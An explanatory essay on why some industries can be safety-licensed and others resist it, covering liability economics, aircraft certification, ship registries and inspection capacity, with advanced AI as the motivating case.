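# Why some industries can be licensed for safety and others resist it

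## What a safety licence is and what it needs to work

Under safety licensing, a government bans a dangerous activity and then permits it, case by case, for those who show a public authority that they will carry it out safely. Governments license the makers of airliners, reactors and vaccines this way, with some success. They have had much less success with small drones, e-cigarettes and encryption software, and since 2023 legislators have been arguing over whether to license developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

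How well a safety licence works depends a lot on how easily the regulator can find the people who need one. A handful of companies, mainly Boeing and Airbus, build the world's large passenger jets, and none of them could design, assemble and sell a new one without the aviation authorities noticing. By contrast, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages the US airwaves, oversees more than three million radio licences, and its officers still drive around with direction-finding equipment looking for unlicensed stations. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, a former FCC chairman recalls a "pirate" station that his agency shut down, which consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement. Radio licences exist mostly to prevent interference, so that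 station was unlikely to kill anyone. But any licensing authority has the same difficulty finding unlicensed operators when people can enter a trade for the price of a laptop.

### A licence and its relatives

A safety licence is permission that a firm must get from a public authority before it may make, sell or operate something. The authority grants it on evidence of safety. The IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which writes safety standards for nuclear power) describes a licence as a legal document in which the regulator authorises specified activities. The permission matters only because anyone without it is barred from the activity, which is why the Brookings commentary calls a licence "an act of exclusion". A licence also places duties on its holder. When the English Parliament began to require licences for alehouses in 1552 to control the disorder in them, keepers who got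 a licence became responsible for how their customers behaved.

The amount of evidence an authority requires varies greatly. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a legal study of the main proposals for regulating AI, describes a demanding case. To sell a vaccine in the United States, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies, details of the manufacturer and a draft label, then waits through a long review and sometimes an inspection of the plant.

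Registration requires much less than licensing. A firm or person files information so that the government knows who is doing what, but no official has to decide whether they do it well. For example, people who agree to act for a foreign government in the United States must register with the Justice Department within ten days. Guha and colleagues call registration a "check-the-box" activity, though they concede that it can be hard to distinguish from licensing and that a scheme's official name is often misleading. American pesticide "registration" is effectively a licence, because it involves a detailed weighing of costs and benefits before approval.

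Disclosure requires a firm to publish facts about its product and leaves buyers to act on them. Liability applies only after somebody gets hurt, when the victim can sue. Economists call controls that apply before the harm, such as licences, *ex ante*, and those that apply after it, such as lawsuits, *ex post*. Supervision, the usual arrangement in banking, is continuous oversight by examiners who have standing access to the firm. A bank also needs a licence to open, but supervision continues afterwards and focuses more on how the whole business is run than on any single product.

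Real regimes mix these. In the United States, the FDA runs a register for the whole medical device industry and a licence for part of it. Every manufacturer that sells there has to register, list its products, and report deaths and serious injuries. The other requirements are light for the lowest-risk devices, but riskier ones can need a factory inspection and then approval before sale.

### Four tasks

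Guha and colleagues say a licensing authority must be able to set criteria, approve applicants, monitor them and revoke licences. IAEA's *Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, a guide for nuclear regulators, similarly lists authorisation, review and assessment, inspection, and enforcement. Both lists fit best when a firm has already come forward. Nuclear regulators can mostly assume that firms will do so, but the FCC can't, so for a comparison across industries it is better to put the search for firms first. A licensing regime then has four tasks: find every firm, judge its safety, check it over time, and stop it if it is unsafe.

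A regulator can easily find firms when there are few of them and each has invested heavily before selling anything. It also helps if the activity consumes something physical that an inspector can count or weigh, as a reactor consumes uranium. Software has no such input, and Guha and colleagues point out that governments trying to control exports of surveillance technology had so much trouble tracking the software that they turned to the hardware it runs on.

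Judging a product's safety depends on having a test that predicts what will happen in use. Car regulators have crash tests, which imitate common car accidents. These tests work because everybody knows what a car is for. A test is harder to write for a product whose uses nobody can list in advance. Without one, a regulator may find every firm in the industry and still have no good grounds for granting or refusing a licence.

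How well a regulator can keep checking licensed firms depends on the number of inspectors relative to firms and on how fast the product changes. A licence describes the product the regulator examined, so if the firm changes it every month, someone has to decide which changes require a new application. Checking can lapse even when the organisations are known and mostly respectable. American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a federal database, but Guha and colleagues cite an analysis that found almost 55 percent of the trials it sampled were in violation.

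A safety licence also needs a regulator that is willing and able to stop violations. In the same case, the law allowed penalties of thousands of dollars a day for late reports, but officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health avoided imposing them. This was a failure of will, since the agencies knew where the sponsors were. Other regulators lack the means to stop a violation. An authority can ground an aircraft or padlock a factory, but shutting down a firm does little about copies of its design or program that have already spread.

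The tasks depend on one another, and strength in one can make up for only a little weakness in another. For example, an excellent safety test is no use if the regulator doesn't know the firm exists.

### Whether to license, and whether it can be done

All of this concerns whether an industry is *tractable*, meaning that the authority could find the firms, judge them and stop the unsafe ones at a cost the state can bear. Whether licensing would be a good idea is a separate question. Guha and colleagues make a similar distinction at the start of their study, asking first whether compliance with a rule would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost, and then whether compliance is feasible at all.

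Whether the state can enforce a licence and whether the licence would do any good are separate questions. A television station is easy to license because it has a mast, a fixed frequency and an audience. Yet the former FCC chairman thinks broadcast licences turned out badly. He says the holders gradually persuaded the government to drop the duties that came with the licence, but kept their protection from competitors. In other cases the danger is real and a licence would help if people obeyed it, but the state has no way of making them.

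The standard economic treatment of the "should" question comes from a professor at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared safety regulation with the threat of lawsuits and named four things that decide between them. (Regulation here covers any binding safety rule; a licence is one way of applying it.)

One factor is who knows more about the risk. If someone is cutting down a tree in their back garden and it might hit the neighbour's garage, they know more about that tree than any agency will. Liability leaves the decision with them and makes them pay for mistakes. Regulators often can't tell one firm's risk from another's, so they set a single standard that is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones. But some hazards take epidemiology or ecology to understand, and a specialist agency may know more about them than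 the firm does.

Another is whether the injurer could pay for the harm. The owner of a hotel that burns down, or of a dam that fails, may owe far more than they have. A third is whether the injurer would face a suit at all. When a worker develops lung cancer, the cause may be the workplace, medical X-rays or nothing that anyone did, and a victim who can't tell which it was will find it hard to sue. Victims are also less likely to sue when the harm takes decades to appear, or when it costs each of a million people a few dollars.

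The last is administrative cost, which favours liability because courts get involved only after an accident, while a regulator spends money every year whether or not one happens.

Shavell tentatively suggested that the existing division of labour roughly fits these four factors, with courts handling ordinary accidents and regulators handling health and environmental hazards. He allowed that interest groups also shape what gets regulated. He compared his theory with familiar cases but used no data on how firms behave.

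### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is *judgment-proof* when its assets are worth less than the harm it could cause, so no court can make it pay in full.

Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one in 1,000. On average it saves society $10 billion × 1/1,000, or $10 million a year, so it is worth buying at any price below that. But suppose the firm deciding whether to buy it has only $100 million in assets. If the accident happens, a court can take that $100 million, and the victims bear the other $9.9 billion. The precaution is therefore worth only $100 million × 1/1,000, or $100,000 a year, to the firm. If it costs $1 million a year, a firm that considers only its own finances won't buy it, even though society would save ten dollars for every dollar spent. If there is only an even chance that the victims would sue, the precaution's value to the firm falls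 to $50,000 a year.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the general form. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. For society, spending should rise until the last dollar cuts expected harm by a dollar, which happens when −*p′(x)h* = 1. The firm stops where −*p′(x)y* = 1. Its benefit from extra care is only *y/h* of the true benefit, or one hundredth in the example.

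This assumes strict liability, under which the injurer pays whether or not it was careless. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which most accident law uses. A firm that meets the court's standard of care owes nothing, so a firm whose assets fall a little short of the harm may still comply to avoid liability. The incentive fails only when assets are well below the harm. A company with $100 million in assets is not small by most standards, but even a large firm can be judgment-proof for something like a nuclear accident, because what matters is the size of its assets relative to the damage.

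### Using both

Governments can combine regulation with liability, and most risky activities face both. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) works out how the two should fit together. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only the spread across firms. A firm that faces lawsuits chooses *x* to minimise *x* + *p(x)·q*·min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance of a suit after an accident. A regulator acting alone sets the level of care that suits the average firm. When firms also face liability, the regulator can set a lower minimum, because the threat of a suit pushes the more dangerous firms above that minimum.

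In his numerical example, firms could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best standard under regulation alone is $86.12 of care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being taken to court, the best standard falls to $70 and affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. With $70,000 in assets and a 65 percent chance of suit, the best standard is $76 and affects more firms. With $60,000 and 50 percent, the threat of suit is too weak to make any firm take more care than the regulator requires, so the best standard returns to $86.12.

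Using regulation and liability together is generally best. Regulation alone does as well when firms have very few assets or are very unlikely to be sued, and liability alone is enough only when firms can pay in full and are certain to be sued. Shavell acknowledges that his model leaves out administrative cost. That may not matter much for an industry of a few large firms, but it could matter a good deal for one with thousands of small firms, because the regulator has to pay to examine each of them even if none ever has an accident.

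### The firms that slip past both

The theory therefore implies relying on regulation for the firms with the least to lose in court, but those are often the firms that regulators have the most trouble with. Where entry is cheap, people come in with few assets, so lawsuits don't deter them. They also come in large numbers, need little equipment, and can close and reopen under another name within days.

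This difficulty doesn't arise in the model, because every firm in it has the same assets and the same chance of being sued, and must meet the standard before it can do business. Shavell remarks in a footnote that imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis. That seems right if evasion is spread evenly across firms, but doubtful if the firms that evade regulation are also the ones that courts can't make pay, because then neither regulation nor liability makes up for the weakness of the other.

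Fines don't solve the problem of firms that can't pay damages, since those firms can't pay large fines either. Shavell accepts that regulating them may need to be backed by criminal penalties. Revoking a licence hurts even a penniless firm, because it loses the business, but only if the firm had a licence.

His 2005 survey covers other remedies. The state could require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance. It could also tax the risk in advance. If the accident in the example has a yearly chance of one in 1,000, the tax would be $10 million a year, which a firm with $100 million could pay even though it could never pay $10 billion. All of these require the state to know that the firm exists. Vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for harm that another causes, is the partial exception. A large contractor that has to pay for its subcontractors' accidents will monitor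 them, and the authorities need only find the contractor. This depends on there being a larger firm, and in the cheapest trades there often isn't one.

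## How aircraft are certified, and why the system holds across borders

If safety licensing works in any industry, it should work for large airliners. Very few companies make them, these companies spend billions before they sell anything, and their customers keep records on every aircraft until it is scrapped. Such companies have little in common with firms that close and reopen under another name.

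A new American airliner needs three kinds of certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States. The FAA approves the design with a type certificate and the factory with a production certificate. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

### From application to first delivery

Early in the process, the maker briefs the FAA on the proposed aircraft and submits formal applications. The FAA's guide *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. An early phase settles the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet. General rules for airliners already exist, but a new design often has a feature that the rules' writers didn't anticipate. The FAA can then add special conditions, grant an exemption, or accept a different safety measure if the maker shows that it protects people equally well.

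Next the maker drafts a certification plan for each regulation, stating which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations will show compliance, and the FAA decides whether those methods are sound. The maker and the FAA therefore do much of their arguing about what counts as safe before anyone flies the aircraft.

The requirements also stay fairly stable while an aircraft is being certified. According to *Aircraft certification*, an overview by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, certification starts from the requirements in force on the day the maker applies. The maker of a large aircraft then has five years to finish, with extensions if necessary. Under the similar American rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, an airliner application lasts five years unless the maker shows at the outset that it needs longer. A maker can therefore design to known rules, but can't keep an application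 open indefinitely to avoid newer ones.

Testing is the most demanding phase. Makers load and fatigue the structure on the ground, fire birds at it, and fly prototypes through conditions that passengers should never meet. Jack Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation who holds up aircraft testing as a better model, describes some of the ground tests. One airframe has to withstand at least 1.5 times the limit load, the largest load engineers expect in service. Another goes through three times the number of flight cycles in its design life. In an engine test, technicians deliberately blow off a fan blade at full power to see whether the casing contains the debris. (Such tests are less informative about failures too rare to appear in a test programme.)

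The FAA also inspects the prototypes to check that they match the drawings, since a test on an aircraft that differs from the design is poor evidence about the design. If everything is in order, the agency issues the type certificate.

For the production certificate, the FAA audits the factory's quality system, its control of materials and its oversight of suppliers. An aircraft with a sound design can still be unsafe if workers leave out bolts, as they did on the Alaska Airlines 737 that lost a panel in flight in January 2024. Finally, someone inspects each finished aircraft and reviews its paperwork before issuing the airworthiness certificate. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* page, last updated in 2020, describes a mandatory inspection that authorised employees of the manufacturer may carry out, whereas Devanney calls the certificate automatic.

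According to the same FAA page, certifying a new type takes five to nine years, and certifying an amended version of an existing type takes three to five. Certification of the 737 MAX as an amended 737 took from January 2012 to March 2017. The FAA's certification service had more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists at the time, covering nearly all civil aircraft, engines and propellers in the country.

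The regulator's fees are small by the standards of the industry. Under the EU fee schedule that took effect in January 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an applicant for a type certificate pays €2,377,030 a year for an aircraft of 55 to 150 tonnes, such as the Boeing 737 or Airbus A320, and €2,885,540 a year for a heavier one. Five years at the lower rate comes to about €12 million.

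Estimates of what a new airliner costs to develop vary widely, but the cost is far more than EASA's fees. *Industry Must Make Developing A New Aircraft Affordable*, by the analyst Tusa, reports that David Calhoun, then chief executive of Boeing, surprised many in the industry by estimating $50 billion for a new single-aisle jet. Another analyst, Aboulafia (2024), called that figure nonsensical in *April 2024 Letter*, because Boeing had expected to spend around $20 billion on a midsize jet it later shelved, which would have been larger and more expensive to develop than a single-aisle one. Even if the true figure were $10 billion, EASA's fees would be roughly a tenth of one percent of it. The maker's own spending on test aircraft and engineers must be much larger than the fees, but most of it is hard to separate from the cost of designing the aircraft.

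### After the aircraft enters service

The holder of a type certificate has obligations for as long as the aircraft flies. If a defect turns up, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying every aircraft of the affected type on the American register. Other authorities normally follow the directives of the country that certified the design.

On 4 November 2025 the left engine of a UPS cargo jet, a 34-year-old MD-11, came off the wing just after the aircraft lifted its nose for takeoff at Louisville, Kentucky. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 14 deaths, 11 of them on the ground. Four days later the FAA barred MD-11s from flying until their operators had inspected them. McDonnell Douglas, which built the MD-11, had merged into Boeing in 1997, so Boeing had the drawings and the duty to work out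 a repair. Regulators can't count on finding a company with that duty in industries where firms often open and close.

They also can't count on finding the product. Airliners are easy to find, partly because owners have a financial reason to document them. The economist Ranson explains in *Why is aviation so safe?* (2026) that an aircraft without its maintenance records is worth little more than its metal and plastic. Buyers even look for mechanics' dirty fingerprints on the pages as a sign that nobody forged them later. Regulators can therefore check whether an airline made a repair by consulting records that the airline already has a financial reason to keep.

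Much of the information behind new directives and design rules comes from accident investigations. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where a crash happens must investigate it. The International Air Transport Association, which represents most of the world's large airlines, looked at investigations from 2019 to 2023 and found that states had completed only 63 percent of the reports as the treaty requires (IATA, 2026). The proportion was 81 percent in the former Soviet states and 19 percent in Africa.

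### How safe flying is now

IATA counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 accidents per million flights. There was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

Other bodies report different numbers. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the common standards, counted 85 accidents in 2025, four of them fatal, a rate of 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures. It counted only scheduled flights, while IATA includes charters but leaves out non-fatal accidents below a certain level of damage. The worst crash of the year killed 260 people in June, when an Air India Boeing 787 came down after takeoff. Both makers' annual reports omit it from their rates because investigators had not yet classified its cause, and neither company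 counts unclassified accidents. The rule is defensible, but it makes the makers' 2025 figures look better than most people would expect.

Licensing works better for the handful of aircraft makers than for the hundreds of airlines, whose accident rates vary widely by region. Over five years, African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights, about fifty times the North Asian rate of 0.18. The number of African accidents is small, and most of those in 2025 involved turboprops, which have a higher accident rate than jets worldwide. But airlines in both regions fly many of the same aircraft types, certified by the same few authorities, so type certification can't explain much of the gap. It probably comes from what happens after delivery, such as maintenance, training, airports and inspection. States score an average of 69 percent in ICAO's audits of how well they oversee aviation safety,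 and the weakest areas include keeping enough qualified staff and following up on problems that inspectors have already found.

### Why makers submit to it

Aircraft makers have commercial as well as legal reasons to take certification seriously. They sell to airlines that employ their own engineers and whose lenders and insurers generally require a valid airworthiness certificate. A jet without one is nearly worthless, so the FAA rarely has to search for uncertified airliners the way the FCC searches for pirate transmitters.

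Customers may also punish manufacturers whose planes crash. Devanney doubts that the FAA has had much effect on safety, and he isn't sure whether that effect has been good or bad. He credits manufacturers' fear of ruin, and gives the example of de Havilland, the British company whose Comet jets broke up in the air in the 1950s. But he also argues that Boeing survived the two 737 MAX crashes only because airlines had so few alternatives, which somewhat weakens his case for relying on fear. There are two large suppliers, both with years-long waiting lists, so an angry airline can't easily switch.

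Ranson's account is more optimistic. He models two airlines deciding whether to share safety information. If neither shares, the public is wary and each earns $1 million. If both share, more people fly and each earns $2 million. If only one shares, it takes customers from its rival and earns $3 million, while the rival makes a loss. Each airline earns more by sharing whatever the other does, so both share. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, acting in their own interest leaves both better off.

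The result follows from payoffs that Ranson chose for illustration and calls simplistic. He also assumes that passengers reward an airline for looking safer than its competitors, but airlines don't seem to want to compete on safety. Airbus once withdrew an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's after many airlines objected. The airlines apparently feared that any talk of unsafe aircraft would frighten people away from flying in general. Such a fear also gives firms a reason to care about safety, including their competitors' safety, because one firm's accident can hurt the whole industry's reputation. That incentive would be weaker in an industry whose customers don't notice accidents or can't tell which industry caused them.

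### Why moving abroad doesn't help

An aircraft maker that found the FAA too strict might get its type certificate from a more relaxed regulator in another country. It could then sell to that country's airlines, but it would have difficulty exporting the aircraft.

The Chicago Convention obliges its members, now 193 states, to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates as long as the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum. This allows a Brazilian airliner to land in Paris without a French inspection of its design. The Convention doesn't oblige France to put an aircraft of foreign design on its own register. The importing authority must itself approve the design first.

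In practice, authorities avoid repeating all of each other's work. Under bilateral agreements, EASA leads the certification of European aircraft while the FAA and its Canadian counterpart validate the result in parallel, and EASA validates American designs in return. Validation is quicker than a full certification because the importing authority relies on the exporting authority's findings and concentrates on selected points. It can examine a design more closely when its confidence falls, as EASA did when it carried out its own review of the 737 MAX before letting it fly again in Europe.

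China's regulator certified the Comac C919, a Chinese single-aisle jet, in 2022, and Chinese airlines have flown it since 2023, but without European or American approval it can't compete for orders from most airlines elsewhere. The head of EASA said in 2025 that European certification would take another three to six years. China is one of the few countries whose home market might support an airliner on its own.

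That restriction matters because airliners are so expensive to develop. Suppose a maker spends $20 billion on a design and earns $10 million per aircraft after the cost of building it. It would have to sell 2,000 aircraft to break even, and very few countries could buy that many. The maker would gain little by moving to a small country with a lenient regulator, because it would still need to satisfy the FAA and EASA. If the design cost only $20 million, the maker would break even after two sales, and the threat of exclusion from Europe would matter much less.

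Airlines and leasing companies have some freedom to choose where they register aircraft. Ranson mentions Guernsey, a Channel Island with its own aircraft registry, whose certificates have the same standing as those of larger states under ICAO's standards. But changing registry doesn't change who approved the design or exempt the aircraft from the rules of the places where it lands. The system is weaker where an airline flies only within its own country, under an authority with few inspectors.

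### Ships and their flags

Shipping has similar international conventions, under the International Maritime Organization, and a similar principle that the country of registration is responsible for safety. Devanney says he would prefer aircraft to be regulated the way ships are, but the history of ship registration gives some reason for caution.

A shipowner can register a vessel in a country where it has no office, crew or trade. Countries that welcome such owners run open registries. The three largest, in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, account for more than 40 percent of the world's cargo-carrying capacity. Registries earn fees from shipowners, so a country that enforces the rules strictly risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Countries also leave most technical surveys of the ships they register to classification societies, private bodies that the owner chooses and pays.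 Many owners deliberately create judgment-proof firms by putting each ship into a separate company, so that after a disaster the victims can pursue only that company, whose main asset may have sunk.

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. France suffered the damage but had no control over the ship's registration. Partly in response, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding in 1982, agreeing to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports and detain those unfit to sail. Other regions later copied the arrangement.

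The Paris authorities also rank flags by their ships' detention record over three years. They have long compared each flag's record with a 7 percent detention rate, allowing a margin for chance. For *N* inspections, the upper and lower limits are 0.07*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93)). With 1,000 inspections, the limits are about 84 and 56. A flag with 84 or more detentions goes on the black list, one with 56 or fewer goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list. Inspectors board ships from black-listed flags more often, which gives owners a commercial reason to prefer a flag with a better record.

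In recent years European inspectors have detained a ship in roughly 3 to 4 percent of inspections. This rate overstates the share of bad ships in the world fleet, because inspectors pick the ones they suspect. It also excludes ships that never call at European ports.

Open registries have mixed records. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the white list for years, while Panama moved to the grey list in 2023. The black list has mostly contained smaller registries, such as those of Comoros, Tanzania and Togo. Port inspections seem to have pushed the large open registries to improve, since a bad record means delays and expense for their customers. Inspections have had much less effect on the tankers that have carried sanctioned oil since 2022, some of which change flags repeatedly or sail under registrations that the supposed flag state never issued.

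Countries that import aircraft decide whether a design is acceptable before they register the aircraft, whereas port officials often discover a ship's problems when it arrives. A shipowner can also buy from many yards, or buy an old vessel cheaply, and then choose which country's flag to fly. Shipping has no equivalent of the type certificate, through which two or three authorities decide whether an aircraft model is viable in the world market.

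### Hunt's study of competition and safety

If competition led aviation firms to cut corners, we would expect to see it when they adopt new technology that promises to save money. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 study for the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt asked whether competition was pushing firms to use one such technology, artificial intelligence, before it was safe. He found limited evidence of a race to the bottom, in which each firm or country lowers its standards to keep up with the rest, and some evidence of a slow race to the top.

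Hunt based these findings on interviews with people in the industry and an analysis of where aviation was already using automation (Gupta, 2020, *Research summary*). Firms were trying AI in predictive maintenance, route planning and decision support, but were holding back from using it in flight control. Military aviation seemed even more cautious than commercial aviation. Airlines had thin profit margins and might have welcomed cheaper operations, but aircraft makers faced slow certification and unsettled technical standards. A crash could also bring the makers fines, lost orders and lasting damage to their reputations, as the 737 MAX had recently shown.

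The findings are plausible, but they come from an already tightly regulated industry. A firm that keeps AI out of flight control may fear crashes, or may know that nobody would certify the system. Interviews can't easily distinguish these motives, and people who work in aviation have some interest in describing it as careful. Gupta calls some of the findings preliminary. Hunt's study is good evidence that competition needn't overwhelm an established licensing regime, but much weaker evidence about how the same firms would behave without one.

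### Did accidents do the work?

Perhaps flying became safe because people spent a century finding out what made aircraft crash, and market structure had little to do with it. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, estimates that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began.

The Comet shows how a disaster can improve a certification test. The aircraft had its British certificate when it entered service in 1952, but two broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. The cabin wall burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, and they traced the failure to metal fatigue, which the existing test had failed to detect. Regulators and makers have treated fatigue far more seriously ever since.

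Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) has the most useful long-run figures. It divides Western-built jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average of fatal accidents for each, as of the latest date when enough jets of that generation were flying.

| Generation | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early automatic flight systems | 2.45 |
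| Second | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Computerised controls that prevent dangerous manoeuvres | 0.04 |

Several of the improvements correspond to known causes of crashes. Accidents in which a working aircraft flew into the ground fell by 87 percent between the second and third generations, after navigation displays and terrain warnings arrived. Loss of control in flight fell by 91 percent between the third and fourth. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. It has a commercial interest in praising the newest generation, since its own jets make nearly four-fifths of that generation's flights. The averages for the first two generations end in about 1981 and 2008, so they also reflect older airports and air traffic control. But the averages for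 the third and fourth generations cover the same ten years, up to 2025, and the newer jets still do better.

The number of makers fell over the same period. Airbus's list includes first-generation jets from eight companies, among them Convair, Vickers and Sud-Aviation, and fourth-generation jets from five. But learning seems to have made flying safer before the industry shrank. According to Boeing, fatal accident rates improved dramatically in the first decade of jet travel, when most of those eight companies were still competing.

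The industry of the 1920s is a better check, because it had many more makers and entry was cheap. After the First World War, Americans could buy surplus army trainers for a few hundred dollars and sell rides in them. According to the US National Academies, the federal government had no formal role in the earliest years of flying. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced the requirement for aircraft certificates. The industry had lobbied for federal rules because it thought people would not fly in large numbers until they trusted aircraft. Certificates didn't make flying safe at once. The usually quoted figure for 1929 is about one fatal airline accident per million miles flown, which would mean thousands of fatal crashes a year at today's traffic.

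Even so, licensing worked to some extent in that crowded market. In March 1931 a wooden-winged Fokker airliner crashed in Kansas, killing Knute Rockne, the most famous football coach in America. The government temporarily grounded the type, and passengers and airlines turned against wooden airliners. Within a few years Douglas was selling the all-metal DC-3, which cost roughly $4 million to develop, compared with more than $14 billion for the Airbus A380 (both in 2004 prices).

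So aircraft licensing could begin without a handful of giant firms, but the product was visible, customers read about crashes, and an official could ground a particular model. High entry costs came later, and certification may have contributed to them. Devanney thinks the FAA has harmed competition.

The objection is right about where the knowledge came from, but it doesn't explain how the knowledge reached every aircraft. Sailors have been learning from wrecks for much longer than pilots have from crashes, and governments wrote the first international convention on safety at sea in 1914, after the *Titanic* sank. Yet more than sixty years later, a coastal state still had to rely on whichever country the shipowner had chosen to register the ship in. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to build each new lesson into its design before the FAA and EASA will approve the design, and it can't do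 without their approval.

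## How many firms an inspectorate can watch

A firm approved before its first sale can still break the rules later, so someone has to inspect it. No agency can afford to inspect every firm constantly. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many firms an agency can keep compliant with the visits its budget allows.

### The basic condition

Suppose that breaking a safety rule saves a firm *g* dollars a year, and that the regulator fines any firm it catches *P* dollars. If punishment were certain, the firm would break the rule only when *g* was more than *P*. That is the starting point of Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), a survey of the economics of enforcement. In practice punishment is rarely certain. If the regulator makes *K* inspections a year, picks firms at random from the *N* in the industry, and always spots a violation when it looks,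 each violator's chance of punishment is *K/N*. A firm that cares only about money will comply when

(*K/N*) × *P* ≥ *g*

Rearranging gives *N* ≤ *KP/g*, so *KP/g* is the largest number of firms that the agency can keep compliant.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 inspections a year and fines violators $1 million, in an industry where breaking the rule saves a firm $50,000. The agency can deter violations in an industry of up to 1,000 × $1,000,000 / $50,000, or 20,000 firms. At that size, each firm has a 1 in 20 chance of an inspection, so a violation costs it $50,000 on average, exactly what it saves. If the industry grows to 40,000 firms and the agency doesn't grow, the average cost of a violation falls to $25,000, and every firm gains by breaking the rule. In a real industry, firms probably wouldn't all start breaking the rule at once, because *g* varies. Firms that would save less than $25,000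 would still comply.

Doubling the fine has the same effect in this formula as doubling inspections, and it looks much cheaper. Economists have taken that option seriously since Gary Becker analysed it in 1968. But a violator can't pay more than it owns, as Polinsky and Shavell point out. If the firms in the example own only $100,000 each, *P* is effectively $100,000 whatever the statute allows, and the agency can keep 2,000 firms compliant instead of 20,000. Threatening to revoke a firm's licence avoids this limit only if the firm believes the regulator would do it, and the firm may not believe that if it is the country's only supplier.

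Inspectors also miss things. If they notice only half of the violations in front of them, the limit of 20,000 falls to 10,000.

### When violators protect one another

In the basic condition, one firm's violation has no effect on another firm's risk of punishment. That changes if finding violators is easy but punishing them is slow. An agency might learn of 100 illegal operators from complaints, but need months of an investigator's and a lawyer's time to prove each case. Each additional violator then slightly lowers the others' chance of being punished.

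In *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), a report to the US Justice Department on crime control, Kleiman described how common offences can "swamp" enforcement. When many people offend, each is less likely to be punished, which keeps offence rates high. He compared offenders to prey animals, which are safer in a herd. Kleiman and Beau Kilmer later developed the idea with game theory and simulations in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), and suggested that it might also apply to regulation.

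To see how swamping works, let *K* now be the number of violators the agency can punish in a year, and *V* the total number of violators. Each violator's chance of punishment is *K/V*, or 1 if *V* is at most *K*. Breaking the rule is therefore profitable once *V* exceeds *KP/g*. This is the same expression as before, but it is now a limit on the number of violators, so an industry can stay under it even with far more firms.

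Suppose the agency can punish five violators a year, the fine is $200,000 and breaking the rule saves $50,000. *P/g* is then 4 and the tipping point is 20 violators. If all the firms in an industry of 10 broke the rule, each would have an even chance of being fined and would pay $100,000 on average, twice what it saved, so mass violation can't last. In an industry of 100 firms, either mass violation or full compliance can last. If all 100 break the rule, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being fined and pays $10,000 on average, less than the $50,000 it saves. If all 100 comply, a firm that breaks the rule on its own will certainly be fined $200,000, so it does better to keep complying.

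The larger industry therefore has two stable outcomes with the same firms and the same agency, and the number of violators at the start determines which one it reaches. With 15 violators, a violation costs about $67,000 on average, and some of those firms will go back to complying. With 25, the average is $40,000, and more firms will start violating.

Stronger enforcement can therefore lead to less punishment. An agency stuck with 100 violators punishes five of them every year, indefinitely. If it could borrow enough staff to punish more than 25 a year, the violators would begin to comply, and once fewer than 20 were left it could send the extra staff back. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) conclude in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* that enforcement has more effect before an illicit market has grown than afterwards. By the same reasoning, a government that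 introduces a licence when a trade has 10 sellers needs far fewer officials than one that waits until there are 100.

An agency that can't borrow staff could instead announce whom it will punish first. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a blog post by Kleiman on The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating it is $15, and the authority can punish only one of them. If both violate, each pays $7.50 on average, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. But if the authority announces that it will punish Al first, Al complies. Bob now knows that he would be the only violator, so he complies too, and the authority punishes nobody. In principle, it could extend the list to any number of people.

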